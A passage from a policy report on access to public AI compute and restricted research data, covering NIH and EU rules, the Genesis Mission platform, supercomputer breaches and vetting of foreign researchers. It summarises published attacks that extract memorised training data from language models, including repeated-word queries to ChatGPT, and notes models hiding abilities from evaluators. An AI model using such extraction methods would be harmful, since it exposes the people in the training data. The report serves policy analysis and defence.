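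Most of the rules on research access apply from March 2029. The rules for genomic and other molecular data apply two years later, so the start-up could not request the human protein data it most wants until 2031. The law relies more on the output check than UK Biobank did, but each country still has to build environments and find people to run them. Inoue argues that such schemes need practical accountability for what happens to the data later, as well as common legal rules.

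### NIH's conditions on its data

NIH has traditionally let approved users download data to their own institutions, so it imposes security conditions there. Since 25 January 2025, users of its controlled-access human genomic data have had to meet NIST SP 800-171 (University of Delaware, *Important Update to NIH Genomic Data Sharing Policy*, 2025). The National Institute of Standards and Technology wrote this standard to protect sensitive but unclassified government information on outside organisations' computers. Its 2020 revision contains 110 requirements, covering areas such as login checks, encryption, activity logs and breach response plans.

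In September 2025, NIH issued common standards for its controlled-access repositories (NIH, 2025, NOT-OD-25-159). The standards apply to NIH-supported repositories where federal employees review access requests. Standard access procedures took effect that November, and the main security rules followed on 25 February 2026. Since then, users of all these repositories, not only the genomic ones, have had to attest that they follow NIH's security practices.

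The accompanying manual, NIH's *Controlled-Access Data Repository Guidebook* (2025), describes requirements that would be awkward for the start-up to meet. A permanent senior employee must make the request, and a different person with authority to bind the company must sign it. Nobody may fill two roles, so the requester, the signatory and the IT director would have to be three different people out of the six employees. An outside collaborator normally has to submit a separate request with identical wording.

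An NIH committee then reviews the project's purpose, design and analysis plan. Approval lasts at most twelve months, after which the start-up must apply to renew it. The repository logs every login and download, including the number of bytes transferred. If the start-up discovers a breach, it has 24 hours to tell NIH and three working days after that to send a detailed report. When the project ends, it must destroy every copy of the data unless a law or government policy requires it to keep one.

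These rules provide the continuing oversight that Inoue recommends, but they rely heavily on users' own statements. The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, has recommended that NIH actively monitor whether researchers comply with its rules on genomic data.

Since April 2025 NIH has also barred institutions in six "countries of concern" (China, Russia, Iran, North Korea, Cuba and Venezuela) from its controlled-access data. Britain has left more to the judgement of individual data holders. UK Biobank banned the hospitals involved in the leak rather than every institution in China, and the Department of Health and Social Care's *Safeguarding UK human genomic data* (2026) lists issues for government-funded data holders to consider when someone applies from abroad. A national ban is simpler to enforce, but it also excludes honest researchers, possibly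 including the one who reported the UK Biobank leak.

NIH extended its rules again in April 2026, this time for people who build software and other tools for its repositories. The *Update to Standard Language for Developer Terms of Access* (2026) requires developers at all NIH controlled-access repositories to accept terms that previously applied only to genomic data. Under these terms, developers must protect the data and also tell NIH within 24 hours if they learn that their work has significant potential to harm participants, their families or communities, or US national security.

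### Harmless data in dangerous combinations

Combining two datasets can reveal much more than either does alone. US officials call this the mosaic effect. In the 1990s Latanya Sweeney, then a graduate student, bought the voter list for Cambridge, Massachusetts, for $20 and compared it with hospital records that had no names. By matching the postcodes, birth dates and sex listed in both, she found the medical records of the state's governor.

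UK Biobank lets a project learn which one-kilometre square or which census area a participant lives in, but never both. Where the two barely overlap, the combination might point to a handful of homes. Totals can also reveal facts about individuals. If one table shows twelve clinic patients with HIV and another shows eleven after leaving out everyone over 90, then exactly one patient over 90 has HIV. An output checker who reviewed the tables separately could approve both and miss this. AI may also make it easier to match records with social media posts and other public information, so the UK Biobank inquiry wants its new estimate of the risk of identification to take account of the latest models.

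Governments also worry that data could expose their own secrets. A hostile intelligence service with enough location data could see which phones spend the day at a military base and where they go at night. This concern led to the US Justice Department's bulk-data rule, which took effect in April 2025. It forbids Americans to sell or license large sets of sensitive personal data to the countries of concern, or to people and companies closely tied to them. The rule covers human genomic data on more than 100 people, protein profiles or precise locations on more than 1,000, and health records on more than 10,000, even if names have been removed or the files encrypted.

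The rule forbids any deal that gives a covered buyer access to bulk genomic or protein data. For other types of data, an American company may hire staff or suppliers from the listed countries, or accept investment from them, if it meets federal security requirements. When an American company sells data to buyers in other foreign countries, the contract must forbid them to pass the data on to the listed countries. The rule exempts work under federal grants and contracts, so NIH's own ban covers research that the rule does not.

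If the start-up used private money to collect protein profiles from 2,000 Americans, it could not sell them to a Chinese drug company. It is less clear whether the start-up could sell a model trained on the profiles.

### Whether a trained model is restricted data

Nobody can read a billion model weights the way an output checker reads a table and see whose records influenced them. At two bytes each, a billion weights take up two gigabytes. That is four times the size of a table with 1,000 characters about each of UK Biobank's 500,000 volunteers, so the model file has room for the whole table. Researchers showed in 2017 that a dishonest developer could hide training data in a model's weights.

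Ordinary training can cause leaks too. In 2021 Nicholas Carlini and colleagues generated a large amount of text with GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model, and picked out 1,800 passages that looked memorised. They confirmed that 604 came word for word from the training data, including some with people's names and contact details. A later study by Carlini's group estimated that another model, GPT-J, had memorised at least 1% of its training text. Larger models memorised more, and passages repeated many times in the training data were more likely to be memorised. In 2023 Milad Nasr and colleagues spent about $200 on queries to ChatGPT and recovered more than 10,000 distinct passages of training data, in part by asking it to repeat a single word forever.

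Medical records may be harder to extract, since each one usually appears far less often than a popular web page. In 2021, Eric Lehman and colleagues trained a language model on hospital notes. Simple methods largely failed to make it reveal which patient had which condition, but the model was tiny by current standards and not designed to write long passages, and stronger attacks may succeed. The research shows that leakage is possible, but how much a model memorises varies with the model and dataset.

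NIH's *Protecting Human Genomic Data when Developing Generative Artificial Intelligence Tools and Applications* (2025) classifies a generative model trained on controlled-access genomic data, including its weights, as a "data derivative". Researchers may train such a model if NIH approves the use, but they may share it only with collaborators who are also approved users. They must give up the model when the project closes, although they can apply to renew the project and keep using it. The notice also forbids pasting controlled-access data into public AI tools.

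Under this rule, the start-up could not sell its protein designer, publish the model's weights or keep them afterwards if it trained the model on NIH's controlled-access genomic data. The notice applies only until NIH issues further guidance. NIH asked researchers how to prevent leaks while encouraging innovation in its *Request for Information on Responsibly Developing and Sharing Generative Artificial Intelligence Tools* (May 2025). The April 2026 terms for software developers still require them to destroy data derivatives when their access ends.

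UK Biobank's inquiry found a "reasonable prospect" that someone could prompt a model to reproduce participants' records. European regulators decide case by case whether a model trained on personal data is anonymous. The European Data Protection Board said in December 2024 that such a model is anonymous only if people are very unlikely to be able to extract that data, whether directly or through queries. The US bulk-data rule applies a similar test in an example about a company selling access to a chatbot that can reproduce the health data it was trained on. If the company knows or should know this, selling access to a buyer covered by the rule is a prohibited sale of the data.

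NIH's approach is easy to apply, but it treats a model that has memorised thousands of genomes the same as one that has memorised none. Testing each model is fairer to developers and allows more useful work to leave the secure environment. However, a model that resists every known attack today may be vulnerable to a new one next year, when it is too late to recall the published weights.

Developers can reduce the risk with a method called differential privacy, which adds random noise during training to limit the influence of any one record. Suppose that D and D′ are two datasets that differ by a single person, and that M is the training procedure. The method guarantees that, for any set S of possible models,

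P[M(D) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε × P[M(D′) ∈ S].

The number ε (epsilon) sets the strength of the protection. If ε is 0.1, adding one patient's record can make any given result at most about 11% more likely. If ε is 8, a value that some machine-learning studies use, the limit is a factor of nearly 3,000, which guarantees very little. Smaller values require more noise, which usually makes the model less accurate, especially for patients with rare diseases.

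Another option is to keep the model inside the secure environment. Foresight, an experimental model trained on records from about 57 million people in England, stayed within NHS England's own system. This reduces the danger of extraction but does not settle whether the training was a proper use of the records. Doctors' organisations objected that patient data collected for COVID-19 research was being used for another purpose, and NHS England paused the project in 2025. medConfidential also disputes the project's claims of success.

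### Delay and cost

Researchers who need several restricted datasets may have to apply separately for each. Antypas quoted one respondent to an early NAIRR survey who wanted to combine data from different states but found that the files came in different formats and required individual requests. Secure platforms can also lack the software researchers need. When UK Biobank moved its users onto its platform in 2024, medical-imaging researchers objected that it could not handle their work, and the charity created a system of exemptions.

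In response to the leak, UK Biobank closed its platform on 23 April 2026, stopped all calculations in progress and emailed 28,582 researchers. It expected to reopen the platform in early May, but it was still closed when the inquiry reported in June. Researchers wrote to complain of missed thesis deadlines, conference submissions and funded milestones. UK Biobank agreed to pay for their storage and the interrupted calculations.

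Defenders of strict controls can point to the same closure. UK Biobank had avoided paying 80 people to check files, and its users then lost all access for more than five weeks. The inquiry concluded that a working output check should make a repeat impossible. That seems too confident, since an automated checker can make mistakes and a determined user could photograph a screen. But the check would make copying large amounts of data much harder.

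Cost is a more persistent complaint. A large university can spread the cost of complying with NIST SP 800-171 across hundreds of projects, while a small college or start-up may have to build a compliant system for one. NIH replies that common standards reduce duplication, because repositories will use similar forms and security rules. This does more to reduce paperwork than to lower the price of secure computers. A shared public environment, such as those the AI Action Plan proposes, would help small institutions more, if it is funded. NIH expects its draft policy to increase demand for controlled-access storage and has asked researchers what additional resources they would need.

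## One secured platform for data, computing and models: the US Genesis Mission

Most public programmes provide either computing or data. The Genesis Mission aims to offer data, computing and AI models through a single login. President Trump launched it by executive order on 24 November 2025 and put it under the Energy Department, which runs 17 national laboratories and some of the world's fastest supercomputers. A year later, the mission had attracted billions of dollars in pledges, but outside teams could use only a small part of the platform described in the order.

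### What the order provides

Section 3 of Executive Order 14363, *Launching the Genesis Mission* (Federal Register, 2025), directs the energy secretary to build an "American Science and Security Platform". The platform must offer supercomputers and secure cloud computing powerful enough to train large models. It must also offer simulation tools, AI agents (programs that carry out a series of steps by themselves) and foundation models for each scientific field it covers. Users should get secure access to datasets, including some owned by companies, and to robotic equipment that can run experiments directed by an AI system.

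The order gives the department wide discretion, because the platform has to provide all this only "to the maximum extent practicable". The order contains no money, so each part depends on what Congress appropriates. The order also creates no right that a court could enforce, so if the department refused the protein start-up access to the platform, the founders could not use section 3 to sue.

The order does set deadlines for building the platform, counted in days from the president's signature.

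| Deadline | Task | What the department did in public |
|---|---|---|
| 23 January 2026 | Propose at least 20 scientific challenges | Published 26 by 13 February |
| 22 February | Identify available computing, storage and networks | Listed 17 infrastructure partners in late March |
| 24 March | Choose initial data and models, and plan how to add outside data securely | Was still setting up its data governance in April |
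| 21 August | Seek to demonstrate the platform on at least one challenge | Showed a recorded demonstration on 22 July |
| 24 November | Report to the president on the first year | Published a fact sheet that day |

The challenges range from designing new materials to digitising eight decades of nuclear research. Nuclear News' *DOE publishes 26 Genesis Mission AI challenges for energy and national security* (2026) reported the list three weeks after the January deadline, but the department only had to send the list to the White House by then, and may have done so on time. The order also called for a review of robotic laboratories by 22 July but did not require the department to publish it.

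Whether the department met the August deadline is harder to judge. It played its video at a summit in Washington after several delays, and FedScoop's *Energy Department demos Genesis Mission platform* (2026) reported that some of the audience were disappointed that it was pre-recorded. The order told the secretary only to "seek to demonstrate" an initial capability, so a video probably satisfies it, but a recording cannot show whether the platform works for a first-time user.

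### The conditions in the order

Section 3(b) requires the department, as the platform's operator, to follow the rules on classified information and federal cybersecurity standards. The department must also secure the platform's supply chain, so it has to consider who makes the platform's chips and software as well as who logs in.

Section 5(c)(iii) requires the secretary to set "uniform and stringent" data-access rules and cybersecurity standards for companies, universities and anyone else outside the federal government who uses the platform's datasets, models or computers. These must require users to comply with classification, privacy and export-control law. Uniform rules could help a small firm, which today may have to meet one set of requirements for a supercomputer and another for each data repository. They could also be stricter than a harmless project needs if the department writes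 them with its most sensitive data in mind.

Clause (iv) requires "the highest standards of vetting and authorization" for users and collaborators but does not define those standards. The department has to decide how thorough the vetting should be, which could range from a passport check to an investigation of someone's whole career.

Clause (ii) requires the secretary to set clear policies on who owns, licenses and sells what the mission produces, including discoveries from experiments that an AI system directed. The Bayh–Dole Act of 1980 settles part of this by usually letting universities and small businesses keep the inventions they make with federal money. But suppose the start-up uploads its enzyme measurements, an agent combines them with a laboratory's data and proposes a new enzyme, and a robot makes it. A US appeals court ruled in 2022 that only a human can be an inventor under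 patent law, so nobody may be able to patent the enzyme if no person contributed enough. The start-up would then have to rely on secrecy, which is difficult if other partners can see what the agent did.

Apart from the ownership policy, these are security conditions. The export-control requirement may keep some results away from hostile countries, but the order does not require anyone to test what a finished model can do, even if it designs proteins.

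The order sets no deadline for anything in section 5(c), and the work on conditions seems to have lagged behind the work on resources. The Department of Energy's *The Genesis Mission Has Launched!* (2026), a set of slides from 27 March, states that an expert group "is devising" the cybersecurity and user-vetting plan and assigns another team to draft terms on intellectual property. By then the department was already inviting outside teams to apply for funding. This matters because the order binds only the department, so a university or company has to follow the rules only once it signs an agreement with the department that includes them.

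### How the American Science Cloud connects the laboratories

Researchers reach the platform through the American Science Cloud, which started in October 2025. Inder Monga, its deputy project lead, told Berkeley Lab that the department's 17 laboratories and 28 user facilities (instruments and computers open to outside scientists) share a fast network but require "dozens of different login systems". A biologist might need one account to image a protein with X-rays in California and another to analyse the image on a supercomputer in Illinois.

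Oak Ridge National Laboratory's *The American Science Cloud for Transformational AI and Accelerated Discovery* describes a system designed to connect these facilities, one that "federates rather than centralizes". Each laboratory keeps running its own machines, and researchers can analyse data where an instrument produced it. Commercial cloud companies add capacity.

Suppose an engineer from the start-up is working with a university on a project that uses several laboratories. In a finished system, her request would go through roughly these steps:

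1. **Login.** Her home institution checks her password and sends the platform a signed message confirming who she is. The platform never handles the password itself, but it has to trust that the institution checks properly.
2. **Search.** She looks for protein data in a central catalogue, which lists what the laboratories hold. The files themselves can stay where they are.
3. **Permission.** The platform checks whether her account may use the dataset and whether it may use a computer rated for data of that sensitivity. She needs both permissions.
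4. **Placement.** A program called a facility coordinator chooses a suitable machine, unless she names one, and starts the job there.
5. **Record.** The system logs what she ran and which data she used.

The third step depends on separate enclaves for different kinds of data. The American Science Cloud's *Webinar Q&A*, from autumn 2025, says the enclaves will cover open data, proprietary data and health records. A user whose project involves only open data should therefore be unable to open patient records, even though she uses the same login page as people who can.

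In the fourth step, the coordinator could send a job to any of several laboratories, but the original design could not split one job between them. Each training run therefore has to fit on a single machine rather than draw on the combined computers of the 17 laboratories.

The Department of Energy's *Genesis Mission Data Team* promises "auditability" and "digital provenance". Provenance is a record of where a dataset came from and how people have changed it. If someone later finds an error in a batch of measurements, the laboratory could use this record to trace which models were trained on that batch. An audit trail also helps after a theft, because investigators can see which accounts opened the stolen files. The data team was still setting up this system in April.

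The Model Access Gateway was the first part of the platform to open to the award winners. It gives them one address for many AI models, some from companies and others that the laboratories run on their own supercomputers. A user generates a key, a long password for programs, and sends it with each question. Use counts against the project's allocation. According to the demonstration video, there is "No waiting on procurement", which helps a university that might otherwise take months to negotiate a contract with each AI company. The gateway also makes it easy to send data to a company's model by mistake, so a team with confidential records needs to know which models run inside the laboratories.

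Many other features arrived late. In late October, the American Science Cloud's *Model Access Gateway (MAG)* page still listed data discovery, model evaluations and workflows run by agents as "planned but not yet active". Users could chat with models, write programs that called them and build simple agents. These features are useful but fall well short of the combined data, computing and robotic laboratories in section 3.

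### Who could log in during 2026

At first, the only users were people inside the department's own system. In autumn 2025, the developers planned to have early versions of the websites ready by January as a proof of concept for a few early users. On 18 May, Childers (2026) told particle physicists in *Intro to AmSC for HEP* that the login system used an approved list that included only Energy Department laboratories. According to the American Science Cloud's *MyAmSC* page, a simplified portal for the gateway's first users was scheduled for 13 July.

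Outsiders got access by winning research awards. At the July summit the department announced 278 winning teams from 342 institutions and said that all of the teams would get to use the platform. Most had won Phase I awards of $500,000 to $750,000, which give a small team nine months to test an idea. Phase II awards give larger teams $6 million to $15 million over three years. In September and October, however, only Phase I teams that the department had individually approved could log in.

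The start-up could have joined a Phase I team, since biotechnology was one of the topics. According to the American Science Cloud's *Getting Started* guide, the team's lead researcher would fill in a questionnaire about the resources the team needs and wait for the department to grant a trial project. The lead researcher would then request an account and ask for the project to appear on the platform. Each of the start-up's employees would apply separately. The login system recognises several national laboratories but few other employers, so they would need special accounts with passwords of at least 16 characters. Platform staff would review each account, and the lead researcher or a deputy would decide who joins the project.

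By early December, the Department of Energy had a web page inviting award winners in general to apply, but the page directed them to the same Phase I guide. Scientists without an award still had no way to get access. NAIRR accepts applications from any US university researcher but does not guarantee access to the laboratories' data.

### Money and partners after one year

Wilkinson (2026), in *1 year into Genesis Mission, Energy official emphasizes need for more funding*, reported in November that around 15 federal agencies had committed more than $5 billion. The Department of Energy's *FACT SHEET* (2026) gives the number of agencies as 20, perhaps because some take part without committing money. The Defense Department, one of the largest contributors, said it was on track to provide over $200 million from its 2026 budget and more than $1.3 billion after that, according to AIP.

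These commitments may not be new money. Glenn Lockwood, a supercomputing specialist, notes on his website that the mission began without additional funding and that the $293 million for research teams was not new investment. If an agency relabels an existing programme, the mission's total rises without any increase in research.

The department received more than 5,000 submissions for its research awards in six weeks and had 297 projects by October, according to the Department of Energy's *Energy Department Announces New Genesis Mission Awards to Advance Super Intelligence* (2026). "Super intelligence" is the department's current term for AI. The department has also opened a supercomputer called Lux at Oak Ridge, Tennessee. According to Lockwood, it has about 10,000 GPUs, nearly twice as many as Britain's Isambard-AI.

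Companies contribute through the Genesis Mission Consortium, which the department set up in February. It had about 40 members in July and around 70 by November, including universities and philanthropies. Over the same period, industry's pledges grew from just over $800 million to $2.5 billion. Wilkinson (2026) reported in *Tech sector pours $2.4B in AI tools, compute credits* that Nvidia had promised $1 billion, AMD $500 million and OpenAI $200 million. Nvidia's pledge is more than thirty times what it offered NAIRR.

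Nearly all of this is in kind, as computing time, access to models, and tokens (the units of text by which companies charge for using a model). As with NAIRR's cloud credits, the gifts probably cost the donors less than their face value. The department also required teams applying for the larger awards to include a private partner, and companies outnumbered universities, laboratories and non-profits in the first group of winners.

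Congress has been less generous. For fiscal year 2027 the White House requested $1.2 billion for a new Office of AI and Quantum, which would run the mission. According to the House Science Committee's *An Overview of the Department of Energy's Fiscal Year 2027 Budget Request*, most of that would have come from cutting the department's Office of Science, the largest US funder of basic research in the physical sciences, from $8.25 billion to $7.14 billion. Together the two offices would have received only about 1% more than the Office of Science gets now.

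Both chambers rejected the new office's budget. A Senate draft from November would cap Genesis work in three other offices at $467.8 million. FASEB's *Washington Update* reports that the House committee instructed the department to keep Genesis projects in line with the original purpose of the programmes that pay for them. This would make it harder, for example, to spend a fusion programme's budget on general AI tools.

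Darío Gil, the under secretary who leads the mission, rejects reports that his office is diverting research funds (Zhang, *Genesis Mission Chief Takes Stock One Year In*, 2026). His critics have a reasonable case, because the budget request would have expanded Genesis while shrinking the office that pays for much of the underlying science. Gil has asked Congress to write the mission into law because a later president could revoke the order (Axios, *Meet the official quietly leading Trump's science and tech push*, 2026).

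The department is operating at 2026 spending levels under a temporary measure that expires on 11 December. The American Science Cloud began with only one year of funding, which is a weak basis for asking companies and universities to trust it with their data.

### Account rules on a shared supercomputer

Each laboratory still has rules for its own machines. Argonne National Laboratory (2026) lists the main rules for its supercomputers near Chicago in a short addendum to the access agreement that users accept.

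Users connect through SSH, a program that lets them type commands on a distant computer over an encrypted link. Argonne requires a passcode token, a device or phone app that produces a new code for each login, so a stolen password is not enough to connect.

Users may not share accounts or tokens, and Argonne does not allow group accounts. The start-up's six employees would need six accounts, even if they took turns on the machine. The computer's logs record only which account was used, so if everyone shared one, Argonne could not tell who had copied a file. It also could not lock out one person without locking out the rest. In two of the three UK Biobank cases, according to the lead researchers, someone got in through a colleague's account.

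Users must also keep their own computers secure and free of malicious software. A token doesn't protect against an intruder who already controls the user's laptop, because the intruder can use the connection once the user logs in. Argonne is unlikely to be able to check every laptop, so it has to trust users to follow this rule.

Finally, users must report suspicious activity and security breaches, including breaches of their own systems. The addendum sets no deadline, whereas NIH gives users of its restricted data 24 hours. Early reporting matters on a shared machine because an intruder who takes over one account may be able to reach other accounts.

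### Past break-ins

In May 2020, operators shut down several of Europe's academic supercomputers within days of one another. The University of Edinburgh cut off access to ARCHER, then Britain's national research supercomputer, after intruders broke into its login computers. Centres in Germany and Switzerland also shut down machines. The security team at EGI, a federation of European research computing centres, reported that attackers were using stolen SSH credentials to move from one victim to another. In at least one group of attacks, they used the machines to mine cryptocurrency.

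The attacks spread because researchers often use more than one centre. Many logged in with an SSH key, a file that proves a user's identity and can replace a password. Some stored keys for one supercomputer on another to move between them easily. An intruder who gained full control of a login computer could collect its users' keys and passwords, then try them elsewhere. ARCHER stayed closed for more than a week. Its users had to replace their passwords and keys, and afterwards needed both to log in.

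Intruders can also get in through software that many organisations share. In 2020 Russian intelligence officers hid malicious code in an update to network-management software from SolarWinds, a Texas company. The White House later said the officers had compromised nine federal agencies and about 100 companies. The Energy Department was one of the victims but said the code had reached only its business networks, not its most important national security functions.

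AI agents, which are meant to do much of the work in Genesis, could make a future break-in harder to trace. FedScoop's *Energy official emphasizes tempo, accountability in reaching key Genesis Mission goals* describes a House hearing in December 2025 at which Gil said scientists could already ask a question and have a program book supercomputer time, analyse the results and start an experiment. Such a program may act through a scientist's account, and the log would then show her name beside commands she never typed. Argonne's ban on sharing accounts clearly covers colleagues, but the addendum does not mention agents. The department's March call for proposals included cybersecurity for AI-driven scientific work as a research topic, which suggests that officials did not consider the problem solved.

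### Whether pooling makes a breach worse

A platform that connects the laboratories' data, computers and models is an attractive target. Members of Congress raised part of this concern at the December hearing, asking about agents without limits and about adversaries who might reverse-engineer the mission's models. Gil promised "a tremendous amount" of protection but also said the country's success depended on running faster.

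It is not obvious that pooling increases the expected damage. Suppose that 17 separate laboratories hold equal amounts of data and that each has a 5% chance of a serious breach in a given year. If the breaches are independent, the chance that at least one laboratory has one is

1 − 0.95¹⁷ ≈ 58%,

but there is almost no chance that all 17 will have one in the same year. Now suppose the laboratories put everything in a single system, which also has a 5% chance of a breach. They would expect a breach only once in twenty years, but it would expose everything. The average loss is the same in both cases: 17 × 0.05 = 0.85 laboratories' worth of data a year. The 5% is invented, but the result holds for any figure.

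Pooling therefore raises the average loss if the combined data is more valuable to a thief than the separate parts, or if the shared system is easier to break into. The mosaic effect suggests that combined data is often more valuable. But a shared system may be better defended. When dozens of teams each run their own login system, any of them could make a mistake, while a common system can require a token from everyone and shut off a stolen account at every laboratory at once.

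The designers of the American Science Cloud hope to get these advantages without putting all the data in one place. If the files stay in separate laboratories and enclaves, a thief who breaks into one should not get the rest. The Energy Department's account of the SolarWinds attack gives this argument some support, since the intruders apparently did not cross from the department's business networks into its most sensitive systems.

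The European attacks show the risk of a common login. Those supercomputers had separate owners and administrators, but the intruders still moved between them because the same people had accounts on several. Single sign-on deliberately creates such a link, so the enclaves have to contain the damage from a stolen login, which they can do only if that login does not open them all. Asking users to prove their identity again before they open more sensitive data would help. Storing the logs on a separate system would also help, because an intruder with full control of a machine can erase the logs kept there.

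Federation also makes it easier to keep working after an attack. When UK Biobank closed its only platform, all its users lost access for weeks. If the American Science Cloud's login failed, a laboratory that had kept its own user accounts could still give its scientists access.

Separate enclaves offer less protection for AI models. Genesis plans to train foundation models on data from many laboratories, and a model's weights can hold traces of everything it trained on. A thief who copied the weights might recover some of that data without breaking into any of the laboratories. Gil told the House hearing that some of the mission's models would have open weights, while others would be classified and handled like sensitive data. To keep the enclaves' data protected after training, the department will have to guard each model as closely as the most sensitive dataset used to train it, unless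 tests show that nobody can extract the data.

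## Workforce programmes and the vetting of people

Enclaves and passcodes do little against someone who has permission to log in, so a platform's security also depends on how its operators choose users. Many users are students, because governments offer training in AI as well as computing power. Training schemes range from a few hours of computing for a class to four years of doctoral funding. Some are open only to citizens and permanent residents, and foreign students who want to work at a US national laboratory may have to answer questions about their co-authors and family.

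### Classes, placements and fellowships

Classroom access reaches the most people for the least money. Under NAIRR, a lecturer applies on behalf of a class. The programme's 6,000 students get computing time but no stipend. A course of 60 students who each need 20 GPU hours would use 1,200 hours, about an eighth of what a first-time British research team can get.

Placements are much smaller and cost more per person. The Office of Science Graduate Student Research programme sends PhD students in AI and many other sciences to a national laboratory for part of their thesis work. In May the Department of Energy (2026) selected 75 students from 55 universities. Each can receive up to $3,600 a month for living expenses, plus travel to and from the laboratory, according to the department's *Benefits* page. They also use the laboratory's equipment and work with one of its scientists, which may be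 worth more to them than the stipend. Applicants must be US citizens or permanent residents, according to the programme's FAQ.

The Genesis Mission has its own fellowship, which has no fellows yet. The Department of Energy's *Energy Department Launches Genesis Mission Graduate Fellowship to Advance American Scientific Leadership* (2026), published on 8 October, announces four-year doctorates for about 100 students, combining AI with another science. Each fellow will do research at a national laboratory or user facility and at a company. The official listing, the Department of Energy's *Genesis Mission Graduate Fellowship Pilot* (2026), invites universities to apply by 12 January 2027 for five awards of $20 million each. This is about $1 million per fellow, far more than a stipend and tuition would cost, so much of the money will presumably go on building the new courses. Only $20 million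 of the total is planned for the first year, and the rest depends on Congress.

On the same day, the Department of Energy (2026) chose 67 early-career scientists to share $96 million. University researchers will get about $875,000 each over five years and laboratory researchers about $2.75 million. The department also added 18 research projects to the Genesis Mission. These awards pay for research, although students often work on such projects. Unlike the placements, the Genesis research awards are open to foreigners. The Department of Energy's *Genesis Mission RFA FAQs* (2026) requires only that staff have the legal right to do the work where they do it.

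Britain also admits some foreign students to its main doctoral scheme. In 2023 UKRI announced £117 million for 12 AI Centres for Doctoral Training, which teach students in groups and fund their PhDs. Students pay no fees and receive a living allowance of at least £20,780 for 2025–26. Universities may give up to 30% of UKRI-funded places to international students.

### Vetting at a US national laboratory

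Suppose a Chinese doctoral student at an American university wants to spend six months at Argonne National Laboratory, testing whether AI models hide dangerous abilities from their evaluators. She has a student visa but no green card (permanent residence). The Department of Energy's *Unclassified Foreign National Access Program* (2026), an order approved in March, governs her visit. The vetting would go roughly like this:

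1. Her host at the laboratory files a request that lists the technology she would use, the parts of the site she would enter, her dates and the department programme that her work would serve.
2. The laboratory checks her passport and visa. Her access cannot outlast her legal right to be in the country.
3. Staff work out which country's rules apply. They consider where she was born, her citizenship and any employer or organisation she represents. If these point to different countries, the strictest rules apply.
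4. She fills in a questionnaire covering ten years of work, her education, patents, publications and co-authors. It also asks whether she has taken money from the Chinese government in the past seven years, whether she has ever served in its military or intelligence services, and whether close relatives work for it. A false answer can lead to prosecution.
5. Counterintelligence officers ask other US agencies whether they hold any information about her. This "indices check" must finish before she starts.
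6. The laboratory compares her topic with the department's Science and Technology Risk Matrix, a list of emerging technologies that other controls do not cover. If the matrix restricts her topic, officials must explain how her visit benefits the United States, and an under secretary makes the final decision.
7. A US citizen approves or refuses the request. Approval lasts at most two years, after which she would have to renew it.

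She would still have to go through the process if she worked from her university, because the order also covers remote access to the department's technology. But visitors doing research under a standard agreement at many of the department's user facilities can skip the sixth step. The order does not apply at all to US citizens who hold another nationality, or to requests for information that is already public or due for publication.

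The Department of Energy's order considers birthplace as well as citizenship. A Canadian citizen who was born in Shanghai and left as a baby would count as a national of a "country of risk". Berkeley Lab's *Countries of Risk* lists these countries as China, Russia, Iran, North Korea and Belarus. A person's affiliation can also bring them under the order, even if they have no family connection to one of these countries. The department's *Frequently Asked Questions for DOE O 142.3B Change 1*, which explains an earlier version of the order, gives the example of a foreigner working on behalf of a university in one of these countries, who must go through the process for that country's nationals.

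Jefferson Lab (2025), in Virginia, told staff in December 2025 that the vetting period for people from the listed countries had grown from seven days to 45. Berkeley Lab warned that approvals could take up to 60 days. If the student joined one of the nine-month Genesis projects, a 60-day wait would take up more than a fifth of it.

An indices check finds only what an agency has already recorded. It can reveal an applicant's known link to an intelligence service, but a young researcher with no record will probably pass whatever her intentions. The questionnaire gives officials more to examine, but they depend on her to answer truthfully and may be unable to check some answers about life in China.

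### Where the rules come from

The order binds the department and, through their contracts, the organisations that run its laboratories. It will probably shape how the department applies the Genesis order, which requires the "highest standards" of vetting but does not define them. Congress has added a stricter rule for the three nuclear weapons laboratories, Los Alamos, Lawrence Livermore and Sandia. Since April 2025 the law has barred citizens and agents of China, Russia, Iran and North Korea from non-public areas that support the nuclear weapons agency's work. The energy secretary can waive the ban by certifying to Congress, at least 30 days before a visit, that the visit serves national security.

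The U.S. Code's *Restrictions on access to national security laboratories by foreign visitors* lets the department admit permanent residents, but the paragraph on the ban in the department's order refers to "any citizen" of the four countries and does not mention this exception. A Chinese physicist with a green card might therefore get a different answer depending on which text an official consulted.

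Senator Marco Rubio proposed a similar ban at all the department's laboratories, but Congress did not adopt it, according to *Congress Poised to Restrict NNSA Labs from Admitting Citizens of Four Countries* (Ambrose, 2024). The Biden administration opposed even the narrower version then before the House, arguing that the sites already screened visitors, according to *White House says proposed NDAA restriction on nuclear site visitors* (ExchangeMonitor, 2024).

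Supercomputer operators add their own sanctions clauses. Although NLR generally allows foreigners to use its machines, even from abroad, it bans citizens of five countries, including Iran but not China. The table shows how the rules combine for a student without a green card.

| Citizenship | Background check for unclassified work | Who approves | NLR supercomputers | Weapons laboratories |
|---|---|---|---|---|
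| A country on none of the department's lists | Usually only for sensitive topics or more secure areas | The laboratory | Open | Open after review |
| China | Always, before access | The laboratory, or an under secretary for restricted topics | Open after vetting | Closed without a waiver |
| Iran | Always, before access | An under secretary or someone more senior | Closed | Closed without a waiver |

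National Security Presidential Memorandum 33 (NSPM-33), which President Trump signed in January 2021, requires agencies to make researchers who seek federal money disclose their outside jobs, funding and foreign affiliations. Institutions that receive more than $50 million a year in federal research funding must also run a research security programme, including cybersecurity, training and rules for foreign travel. The disclosure rules also apply to Americans, whom a rule based on citizenship would miss. Charles Lieber, an American chemist at Harvard, was secretly taking money from a Chinese university and a state recruitment programme, and a jury convicted him in 2021 of lying to federal investigators about it.

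### Britain's clearance scheme

Britain vets many foreign researchers before they arrive, whether or not they will use public compute. Under the Academic Technology Approval Scheme (ATAS), the Foreign Office checks people who plan postgraduate study or research in subjects, including AI, that could contribute to advanced military technology or weapons of mass destruction. Citizens of EU countries, the United States, Japan and several other allies are exempt. Other applicants who need immigration permission must get a certificate for a specific project and institution.

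ATAS has no list of banned nationalities, so a Chinese student and an Indian student go through the same process. The Guardian reported in 2023 that the Foreign Office had rejected 1,104 scientists and postgraduates under the scheme in 2022, up from 128 in 2020 and 13 in 2016. Part of the increase must reflect the scheme's extension in 2021 from students to research staff.

The British check, ATAS, happens earlier and can do more damage to a career. If Argonne turned the Chinese student away, she could continue her doctorate at her university, but an ATAS refusal would stop her from starting one in Britain. An applicant who passes, however, can work on the approved project without a new government check for every laboratory she visits.

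### The argument for nationality rules

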